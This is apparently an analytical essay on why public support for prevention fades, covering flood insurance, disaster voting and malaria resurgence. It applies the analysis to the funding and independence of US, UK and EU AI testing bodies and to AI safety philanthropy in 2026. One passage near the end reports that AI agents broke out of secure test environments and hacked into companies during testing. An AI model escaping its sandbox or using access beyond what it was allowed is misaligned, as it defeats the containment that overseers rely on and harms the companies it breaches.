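Flood insurance shows forgetting more clearly, because the danger of a flood changes little from year to year. American homeowners decide each year whether to buy it, at prices set by the federal government. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) tracks the number of policies per person in thousands of communities from 1990 to 2007. It compares each community's insurance before and after a large flood, using other communities in the same state and year to remove wider trends.

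Gallagher found no trend in flood insurance take-up before a flood. Take-up rose by 8 percent in the year of the flood and was 9 percent above its earlier level a year later. The increase then shrank by roughly one percentage point a year, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. A second flood in the same community produced the same rise and fall. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) used data from Georgia for 1978 to 2010 and also found an increase that quickly faded.

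New information is a poor explanation for the decline. Prices barely moved in real terms, the authorities rarely changed the official flood maps, and a flood in one year did not make a flood in the next any more or less likely. Gallagher instead tested a model in which people estimate the danger from past floods but give older years less weight. Leaving out the beliefs they start with, it is:

estimated yearly chance of a flood = weighted number of past floods / weighted number of past years

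Here a year *k* years ago has weight δ^*k*. If δ is 1, people weight every year equally. With fifty years of records, one new flood then raises the estimate by about 2 percentage points, and each dry year afterwards lowers it by about 2 percent of its value. If δ is 0.9, the whole record never has more weight than ten fully weighted years, however long it is. A new flood then raises the estimate by about 10 points, and each dry year lowers it by a tenth of its value. A δ below 1 fitted the purchases best, because the model with δ equal to 1 predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline.

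Insurance coverage may fall even if no one forgets the flood, because some homeowners may move away and be replaced by people who may never have heard of it. In support of this explanation, Gallagher found that insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations but stayed high in shrinking ones. However, counties with more people moving in did not show a clearly different pattern, which counts against it.

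The distinction matters for a government office, where the officials who handled the last emergency may all leave within a few years. Written handovers and regular exercises would preserve what they knew, but a public awareness campaign would not.

News coverage can revive concern, but not in close proportion to people's actual risk. Homeowners who escaped a flood but shared a television market with its victims increased their flood insurance by about a third as much as the victims did. They reacted just as strongly when the flooded area had a different flood history from their own area, even though such a flood was weaker evidence about their own risk.

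### Voters reward relief more than prevention

Politicians have another reason to neglect prevention, even when everyone remembers the danger. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) combines county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in the three years before each election. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. It examines how changes in each kind of spending within a county related to the vote for the president's party, allowing for disaster damage and national swings.

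Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Yet spending on preparedness was good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage in one four-year election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. Their standard errors imply a range of roughly $3 to $27 for the lifetime figure. The $15 is also an average, and the next project would probably return less than the urgent ones already funded. Even a return of $3 would justify more spending, provided the next project is not much worse than average.

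The data do not strongly support short electoral horizons as the explanation for the voting pattern. Even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes, and relief won about as many votes in the three years before an election as in the final year alone. The form of the spending mattered more. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness money also went to shared protection, so the study cannot show whether voters would reward prevention that reached them personally.

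It also doesn't show that voters oppose prevention. They may not notice it, or may doubt that it works. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes research finding that voters care more about preparedness than legislators think. Healy and Malhotra discuss Project Impact, a programme that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for local preparedness. Compared with the previous election, the president's party did 1.9 percent better in those counties than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain this, but the result suggests that prevention can earn some credit when people see it.

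A disaster can briefly make voters willing to pay for protection. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, with 64 percent in favour. But it is hard to finish the work before that willingness passes. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

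Pandemic aid is in an even weaker political position than levees, because most of the first people it protects live in other countries and cannot vote for the politicians who fund it.

### Successful prevention removes the evidence of need

A prevention programme is partly responsible for the harm figures that people use to judge it:

observed harm = harm without the programme × (1 − share prevented)

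Suppose a country with a safety programme has one serious incident a year. Without the programme it might have had ten, which would mean the programme prevents 90 percent of them, or it might still have had one, which would mean the programme prevents none. The incident count is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone whether the programme is worth keeping.

Malaria shows unusually directly what happens when support for prevention fades, because mosquitoes usually remain after the disease has gone. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) searched the literature and found 75 cases, in 61 countries from the 1930s to the 2000s, in which malaria rose again after control efforts had reduced it. Published accounts attributed 68 of these (91 percent) at least partly to a weakened control programme. A little over half of those 68 involved shortages of money or other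 resources.

In some cases, success led directly to cuts in malaria control. Thailand's foreign donor phased out its support in 1970, after the share of blood samples testing positive had fallen to 1.7 percent. Six years later the share was 8 percent. Swaziland cut its malaria staff from 36 to seven once the disease no longer seemed a public health problem, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. Sri Lanka had 17 cases in 1963, stopped spraying houses with insecticide the next year in line with WHO guidance on eradication, and had 538,000 cases in 1969.

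The 91 percent figure does not show how often success causes a programme to decline, because war, poor management and the planned end of trials also weakened programmes. In many cases nobody recorded why the money stopped. Only 16 percent of the suggested causes were backed by detailed analysis, although most of those were also weakened programmes. The review also started from resurgences, so it cannot show how likely a cut is to lead to one. Cohen and colleagues found later resurgences in only four of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria completely.

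A recent interruption on Bioko Island, in Equatorial Guinea, provides better evidence about a single programme. Delays in funding negotiations stopped house spraying for much of 2024. *Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island* (Galick, Hergott and colleagues, 2025) reports that confirmed malaria cases were 41 percent above the average for the previous three years. The paper estimates that uninterrupted control would have prevented about a quarter of that year's cases (range 12 to 36 percent). A new hospital opened in the same year and may have raised the count, but cases fell quickly once spraying resumed, including at that hospital.

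A pause can only reveal a programme's value this way if the harm appears quickly and officials can reverse it, so it is a poor test for programmes that guard against rare catastrophes. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, there is an 82 percent chance of ten quiet years. If a programme halves that yearly risk, the chance rises to 90 percent. Ten quiet years are therefore almost as likely without the programme as with it, and are weak evidence of whether it works.

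AI testing has the same difficulty. If testers find that a new model can help with cyberattacks and its developer fixes the problem before release, the public sees nothing unusual. A testing institute will have trouble defending its budget in a year without incidents unless it records what it found, what the developer changed and what might otherwise have happened.

### When falling support is a correction

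Support may also fade because the earlier spending was too high. Governments buy in a hurry after a disaster, when officials would rather waste money than face blame for the next one. If a budget jumps from too little to too much, part of the later decline is an improvement.

There is some evidence for this. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the United States may have paid excessive attention to airline security after the attacks of September 2001. Gallagher notes that some homeowners may buy too much insurance after a flood, since most pay 30 to 40 percent more than their expected losses. Money can also go to the wrong things. Research described by Think Global Health found no meaningful link between how well countries did during covid-19 and traditional measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity. Trust in government predicted outcomes better. Cutting a capacity that made no difference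 would be sensible even if the danger of a pandemic were unchanged.

The objection is less convincing for the aid that followed Ebola. The World Bank had estimated that a preparedness system for all low- and middle-income countries would cost $3.4 billion a year, more than three times the 2015 peak in international spending. The comparison is imperfect, because those countries could pay for part of the system themselves and the Bank has an interest in larger programmes. Still, international spending never came near the estimated need, so it probably did not fall because it was too high.

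To tell whether a budget cut was a correction or neglect, a planner needs estimates of the danger from before and after the cut, both made by people whose jobs do not depend on the budget. In the flood study, the official maps provided these estimates.

The planner should also separate emergency response from standing capacity, because response spending ought to fall when the emergency ends. For standing capacity, the planner should look at what the last dollar spent achieved. If the government cut projects that prevented little, it was probably correcting an excess, but cuts spread evenly across good and bad projects suggest that nobody checked which ones worked.

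A government's reaction to the next disaster can also help show why it cut a programme. Someone who has already allowed for an occasional flood has little reason to change plans when one arrives. So if a government cuts a programme as unnecessary and then rushes to rebuild it after an event its own experts had predicted, it probably had not weighed the danger carefully when it made the cut.

Several causes can operate at once, so a planner may find more than one of these signs.

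| Why support fades | Sign that reveals it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Attention moves on | News coverage and questions in parliament fall before the budget does, while another problem gains both | Create the institution and its legal powers while concern is high |
| Memory decays | Support falls steadily with time since the last disaster, and faster where residents or officials have changed | Regular exercises, written handovers, insurance or contracts that renew automatically |
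| Voters reward relief more than prevention | Politicians fund relief readily but leave prevention short, even when the danger is in the news | Prevention that people can see locally, and budgets that do not depend on a yearly vote |
| Prevention hides its own value | People who propose the cut cite the low number of incidents, and harm returns where work pauses | Records of near misses and published estimates of harm without the programme |
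| Political priorities change | Cuts hit many unrelated programmes at once, including those facing a visible emergency | Several independent funders |
| Earlier spending was excessive | Independent estimates of the danger have fallen, or the cut removes work that prevented little | Accept the cut and protect the core capacity |

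## Checking how exposed government AI testing and regulation are

Assessing how well a government body can test or regulate AI requires checking its budget, but also how long the funding lasts, the body's legal basis, who leads it, how many specialists it employs, whether it publishes its findings, and who could interfere with them.

The answers help distinguish a stop-go cycle from steady underfunding or a change in political aims. A change in aims alters a body's name, tasks and reporting lines, and it follows elections and appointments more closely than it follows incidents.

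The table applies the audit to three bodies as they stood in late 2026: the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the UK's AI Security Institute, and the European AI Office, which enforces part of the European Union's AI law.

| | CAISSI | AI Security Institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year | £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus £120 million over an unstated period | About €46.5 million at the start |
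| Legal basis | No statute; a House committee approved a bill in June | No statute | The AI Act of 2024 |
| Leadership | Acting director only | Two directors | Head of a Commission directorate |
| Staff | Very few | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140 planned in 2024, for all its tasks |
| Publication | Stopped by August | Regular | Mostly rules and guidance |
| Independence | Part of the Commerce Department, with growing White House control | Part of a ministry | Part of the European Commission |

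### The American centre: little money and a new purpose

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute grew out of an executive order by President Biden and had no statute of its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the renaming as more than cosmetic, because the emphasis moved from safety to standards and innovation while the administration loosened federal oversight more widely. The centre got its current name between July and October 2026. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

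Its funding has barely changed under any of these names. Congress allotted the institute up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year and the same for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would employ 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. That sum is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

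The centre's leadership has been much less stable than its budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of the parent institute has since run the centre as acting director, alongside an existing job.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that around the same time the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not release it. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. When an AI test is unpublished, the developer may still fix the faults that the testers found, but nobody outside government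 can check the results as car buyers and rival manufacturers can with crash tests.

Control of the centre is moving towards the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited those two to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Two former officials separately told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. All these accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they agree on the direction of the change.

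### Would closeness to the president help?

Some observers reasonably think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Test results are of little use if nobody with authority reads them before a model's release. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The president also has far more influence than a small technical office over what the administration asks Congress to fund.

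But Congress sets the amount, and the centre still had $10 million a year in November. The centre is also small, so losing three senior people matters a lot if they no longer supervise its testing. And if the centre's standing depends on one president's interest, it could fall when that president loses interest or leaves office.

Critics worry that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Neither ABC News nor Reuters describes a case of this, but outsiders would struggle to notice one while the reports remain unpublished. The move would be less worrying if the centre resumed publication and the White House could not edit the results.

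### The House bill

In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current sum. But authorising money only permits Congress to spend it. Congress has to provide it through separate spending laws, normally one year at a time, so the centre could be established in law and still receive $10 million a year.

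The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, called $20 million "insufficient" for the work the bill gives the centre. He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. A second amendment, to remove a limit on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, was also withdrawn. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want a dispute about money to endanger the bill.

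That was probably a sensible order, since legal authority tends to outlast a budget. But even with the increase, the sums are small. The six-year total is $120 million, less than the British government added to its institute's budget in a single announcement four months later.

### The British institute: a flat plan that lasted a year

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. The American institute's political aims changed in much the same way four months later, but the British institute kept its specialists and most of its money.

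The government's 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), published plans showing £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. According to a footnote, the money is meant "to maintain current operations".

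Inflation erodes a flat budget like this one. The budget first falls by 9 percent, from £66 million to £60 million, and if prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy 16 percent less than £66 million did in 2025/26. The department did have money for other research. Over the same period it planned to raise the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, by 13 percent, and to more than double that of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs riskier projects.

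Meanwhile, the institute had more to test. It found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Doubling every five months multiplies the length by 5.3 in a year, compared with 2.8 for doubling every eight months. The cost of testing need not grow as fast, because testers can automate some of the work and computing gets cheaper. Still, an institute that can only maintain its current operations will probably test a shrinking share of what new models can do.

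### The extra £120 million

The flat funding plan lasted less than a year. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. The Treasury justified the money partly on economic grounds, arguing that AI will bring growth only if public services and infrastructure can withstand the threats that come with it.

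The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million has to cover, even though the same announcement gives a yearly figure for research on AI and jobs. The number of years makes a large difference to annual spending. The following figures assume that the £60 million a year continues and that the institute spends the new money on top of it in equal yearly amounts.

| Years covered by the £120 million | Yearly budget meanwhile | Fall when it ends |
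|---|---|---|
| One | £180 million | 67% |
| Two | £120 million | 50% |
| Three | £100 million | 40% |
| Four | £90 million | 33% |

In every row, funding drops sharply at the end unless the government renews the money. A one-year surge would be the worst option for a body that depends on scarce specialists, because it would have to triple its spending and then cut it by two-thirds. A three-year surge would last until March 2030, when the department's published plan also ends. The institute could make the drop less disruptive by spending the first part of the money on computing and equipment, which it can stop buying without dismissing anyone, and by adding permanent posts only as fast as its £60 million base could support them later.

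Larger figures in circulation are not the institute's budget. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, mentions another £500 million from the October Budget, but this also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The £60 million is not guaranteed either. DSIT describes its figures as a guide and says that it may move money between years or away from work that is not delivering. This flexibility could let ministers respond within months to evidence that nobody had when they made the plan. But a government that can increase a settlement in October can also cut it, and might be tempted to do so after four quiet years.

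### The letter to the Prime Minister

The institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors said they were "highly uncertain" about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

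A planner should treat the letter as evidence from people who are well informed but have a stake in the matter, because an institute that studies a danger gains when the government takes that danger seriously. However, the directors wrote it five weeks after the Treasury had promised the £120 million, so they were not asking for that money. Other testers can also check the measurements of how quickly cyber abilities are growing. The prediction about control is harder to check and depends more on the directors' judgement.

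Burnham said that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as a public issue since July. Public interest could fade just as quickly, which is a risk for the institute's staffing in 2029. Burnham also gave the institute the job of publishing details of international standards before the next G20 meeting, and the government has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies. The Prime Minister's Office did not name an additional sum for these tasks. The new work could make the institute harder to cut, since foreign governments would notice, but it could also take specialists away from testing.

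The AI Security Institute can still recruit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies pay, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. It also publishes results that others can use. For example, it found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

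Its independence is less secure than this record suggests. The institute is a directorate of its department, so ministers can change its purpose without asking Parliament, as they did in 2025. Burnham asked it to publish the November letter, which supported the government's policy. Publishing a finding that embarrassed ministers, or an AI company whose cooperation they wanted, would be a better test of its independence. The government has growing reasons to stay on good terms with those companies, because its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, will receive up to £200 million worth of access to AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

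### The European AI Office: strong powers and uncertain staffing

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in early 2024 within its department for digital policy. Unlike both national institutes, the Office has a statute that lets it make companies cooperate. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can also evaluate the models itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as adopted let the Commission use these powers from August 2026, though the EU has since postponed some of the law's other deadlines.

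Changing the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so a new Commission cannot end this arrangement on its own, the way an American president can revoke an executive order. That makes the legal basis the most durable of the three.

The Office's resources are harder to judge. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would employ more than 140 people, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Only one of its five original units dealt with AI safety. The others covered regulation, robotics, support for innovation and the use of AI for social benefit, so its total staff is not a good comparison with the British institute's 100 or more technical staff. The Office's reported starting budget of about €46.5 million came from existing EU funds.

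Both figures date from before the Office had enforcement duties. The useful numbers now are how many people in the safety unit can evaluate a model, how many of the unit's posts are vacant, and how much computing power it can use. The EU sets its spending limits for seven years at a time, and the current period ends in December 2027, about 16 months after the planned start of enforcement.

The Office also faces political pressures, because the Commission is supposed to enforce the rules, help European AI companies grow and manage trade relations with the United States, where most of the largest developers are based. Weak enforcement might reflect a lack of specialists, a wish to avoid a trade dispute, or a judgement that companies are already complying. A list of the cases officials wanted to open, with the reasons each was or was not opened, would be much more useful than a budget for telling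 these explanations apart.

### A weaker American centre in a year of alarm

So far, the British record fits the first half of a stop-go cycle. By August, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies, and Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported that month that members of Congress were demanding urgent action. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI could cause human extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Public attention surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #81*), and the British money followed in October.

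The American centre got no similar boost. In November it still had no permanent director and no published reports, and its budget was unchanged. In September Trump had asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but the administration had not said how it would check whether they complied. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

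The first director left in April and the second in July, before concern surged in September, so rising concern did not cause the departures. A stop-go cycle does not explain why nobody repaired the damage once concern was high. More money could still arrive after a delay, since Congress usually decides spending once a year and the House bill would double the centre's authorised funding.

The American government may also be testing more than the public can see. In September it wanted its own agencies to review new models before British testers did, and Reuters describes a role for CAISI in testing models before release. A count of the models tested in 2025 and 2026, with the staff time spent on each, would show whether testing had declined or only become less visible. For now, there is strong evidence that the centre has lost stable leadership and public reporting, but weaker evidence that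 it has lost technical ability.

Steady low funding and a change of political aim explain the American record better than a cycle does. Funding never rose far enough to fall, and the changes of name and control followed the new administration's policies. The change of aim is not necessarily a mistake, since voters elected a government that wanted lighter regulation, and it could reasonably argue that companies know their own models best or that a small centre avoids duplicating their tests. The argument would be more convincing if the administration published the results of those tests, which it could do while still regulating lightly.

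A longer budget settlement would not have kept either director in post or the reports in print, and guaranteeing $10 million a year might only have preserved a centre that was too small. In Britain, by contrast, the length of the settlement is the main open question. The government there was right to raise spending after new evidence of danger.

The European record is too short to show a cycle. The Office's powers are secure for now, but it has yet to prove that it can use them. Its first contested case will test this, because a large AI company can afford to challenge the evidence line by line, and the Office will need people who can defend it.

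## Checking how exposed AI safety research money is

Private donors pay for much of the AI safety research done outside governments and AI companies. They can cut funding faster than a legislature can because they don't need a vote. An audit of their money should check whether it depends on a few donors, whether those donors' wealth rises and falls with AI share prices, and whether funding is growing too fast for researchers and grantmakers to absorb.

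### The loss of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund was a charitable fund attached to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and most of its money came from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle give away as much as $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth $20 million. The fund usually decided within 72 hours on grants proposed by its network of outside recommenders.

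FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team resigned the same day and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants. A US jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The largest published figure overstates what safety researchers lost. FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to a New York Times count cited in *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*. But $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, which had already received it. The other organisations shared about $30 million. The bigger loss was money that people had been counting on for later years. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts this at several hundred million dollars a year across all the causes the fund supported.

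People had already made plans around these promises. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022 with a promised grant of $158,000. The money had not arrived when FTX failed. The college gave Kettnaker until 31 January to find other funding, and Kettnaker found none and left on 1 February. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each.

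Even those who had received their money could not safely spend it. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order people to return payments made in the 90 days before a filing, and FTX had two years to bring such claims. One lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients, who had been given between $100,000 and $2 million each, had been in touch. None of those the lawyer had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023, but researchers take a risk if they hire someone with a grant they might have to repay.

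### The other large funder had lost money too

The obvious funder to step in was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and draws most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It invited applications from people whose grants had never arrived and from people who wanted to set theirs aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individuals change their career plans, and supported some organisations through separate grants.

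But Open Philanthropy's own assets had fallen by roughly half during 2022. It attributes much of the fall to the price of shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) that it was pausing most new commitments on AI risk, pandemics and related work. He cited the fall in Meta shares and the FTX collapse, which would bring it more applicants. A researcher with one grant from each funder would have seemed well protected in June 2022. By November, one funder had gone and the other had paused most new commitments.

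The pause lasted only until about the end of the year. To set a new standard, staff ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months and asked which they would still make. Karnofsky estimated in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) that about 55 percent of the money would have passed, with a range of 40 to 70 percent. He added that this did not make the other grants bad, since there were now more applicants for the money available.

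Part of this was a healthy correction. Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some giving in the FTX years, and a tougher standard is a reasonable response to having less money and more good applicants. The total it recommended across all causes also rose, from about $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, although it changed its plans midway through 2022 because of the stock market.

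Its spending could rise while its assets fell because it had been spending well below what it could afford. Karnofsky calculated that, at a real return of 5 percent, a donor who spends about 8 percent of the initial capital each year will exhaust it in 20 years. A donor with $10 billion could therefore spend $800 million a year. If it gives only $400 million and its capital halves, it can continue at that rate without cutting grants. A donor already giving $800 million would have to cut by half or run out much sooner. The same fall in share prices therefore does more harm after rapid growth in giving has closed the gap between what a donor spends and what it can afford.

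New funders replaced little of the loss. Four of the five grantmaking bodies launched in 2023 together committed between $8.5 million and $9.7 million, some of it from existing donors, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*.

### Who pays in 2026

Estimates compiled in August 2026 from funders' public statements show that funding has grown a lot and depends somewhat less on one source. The table covers the nine funders with figures for both years.

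| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
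| Manifund, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact | $6 million | $30 million | 4 |
| Total | $541 million | $1,780 million | 107 |

On these figures, giving will more than triple in a year, and Coefficient Giving's share will fall from 74 to 56 percent. A standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of the funders' shares. Dividing one by the result gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated:

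effective number of funders = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

This comes to 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. The nine listed funders therefore offer about as much protection as two or three equal funders would.

The 2026 column is partly guesswork. Longview's $350 million is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes. Its AI programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so not all of the $250 million will pay for what the field usually considers safety research.

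The largest number, $1 billion for AI safety from Coefficient Giving, is the least certain. It would be a huge increase, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its 2025 total for all causes at just over $1 billion. The letter, from March, also warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. If that giving stayed at $400 million, the nine funders would give $1,180 million in total, a little over twice their 2025 total, and Coefficient Giving's share would drop to 34 percent. The field would look more diverse only because its main funder had given less than expected, so an auditor should always read the share alongside the total.

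The $400 million figure for 2025 is also inexact. It covers only grants that Coefficient Giving has published, and it includes a general fund for catastrophic risks.

Some money may also be counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which then makes its own grants. This hardly changes the total, because the funders that pass money on are small, but a charity that counts its donors can greatly overestimate how many independent sources it has. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, started with money from Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, among others. Tallinn also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz and Tuna still supply roughly four-fifths of what Coefficient Giving directs. A charity with grants from all three organisations may therefore depend mostly on two fortunes, Tallinn's and that of Moskovitz and Tuna.

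The remedy is to trace each grant back to its original source. Suppose a research institute receives $5 million from one large donor, $3 million from a small fund and $2 million from a government. The large donor directly provides half the institute's budget, but if it also supplies half of the small fund's money, its true share is 65 percent.

### Can the field absorb this much money?

Coefficient Giving more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The earlier doubling of the US National Institutes of Health budget showed that such growth can draw in more people than later budgets can support.

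One rough test is to compare the growth of money with the growth of projects worth funding. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2024 that the set of projects above its standard, across all catastrophic risks, had been growing by around 50 percent a year, and that this growth might be slowing. If that rate held while money grew 3.3-fold in a year, the money available per good project would more than double. Funders would then have to give larger grants, accept weaker projects or leave money unspent.

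The test may be too pessimistic, because the field had a backlog of unfunded proposals. Two small funders received about 1,100 applications between them in 2023 and could pay for few of them. Technical progress has also created more useful work to do. Coefficient Giving judged in early 2025 that better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, and that progress now depended mainly on money and people rather than on finding promising questions. Experiments on large models also use a lot of computing power, so a team can spend more without hiring anyone.

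The supply of experienced people is harder to increase. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, received its first grant of $250,000 in 2019, and its first group had five fellows. It now runs several groups a year of around 100 people each, and it reports that over 80 percent of former participants work full-time in the field. It accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, which suggests that many people want to enter. But the programme took years to reach this size, and senior researchers have to supervise the newcomers.

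Grantmakers are scarce too. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy had one person working primarily on technical safety grants. The 2026 estimates imply about $14 million per staff member at Coefficient Giving, $27 million at Longview and $125 million at the OpenAI Foundation. A high figure doesn't prove careless giving, because a few large grants to established institutions need little staff time. But having few staff limits how many small or new organisations a funder can examine, and so how quickly the field can gain the new teams it would need to use the money.

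Coefficient Giving has noticed this problem and would accept slower growth in 2026 to have new organisations ready for 2027 and 2028. Founding them takes more of its staff's time per dollar at first, but they can absorb much more money later. This is sensible if the money lasts that long. If an organisation opens in 2027 with a single donor and that donor's shares fall in 2028, the fall will come when the organisation is most fragile.

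### What a crash in AI shares would do

The writer Benjamin Todd pointed out in 2024 that many donors to AI safety hold shares in technology companies or stakes in AI developers such as Anthropic. If investors lose confidence in AI, these holdings will fall, and other shares and cryptocurrencies will probably fall too, so even a donor who has sold every AI share is still exposed. Todd thought donors' capital could halve, though he expected the effect on funding to be smaller than in 2023.

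Todd also expected public opinion to turn. People who had warned about powerful AI would look as though they had fallen for a bubble, and new laws would become harder to pass for some years. Projects would close, morale would suffer and critics would become bolder, which could frighten off more donors.

If AI shares fall because AI is advancing more slowly than expected, the danger is further off and the field can manage with less money for a while. Some donors hold AI shares for this reason, so that they will have the most money when AI advances fastest. But share prices can also fall because interest rates rise, or because developers fail to turn capable models into profits. Donors then lose money even though the models keep improving. Holding AI shares also creates a conflict of interest, since a donor may hesitate to fund work that would make an AI company less valuable.

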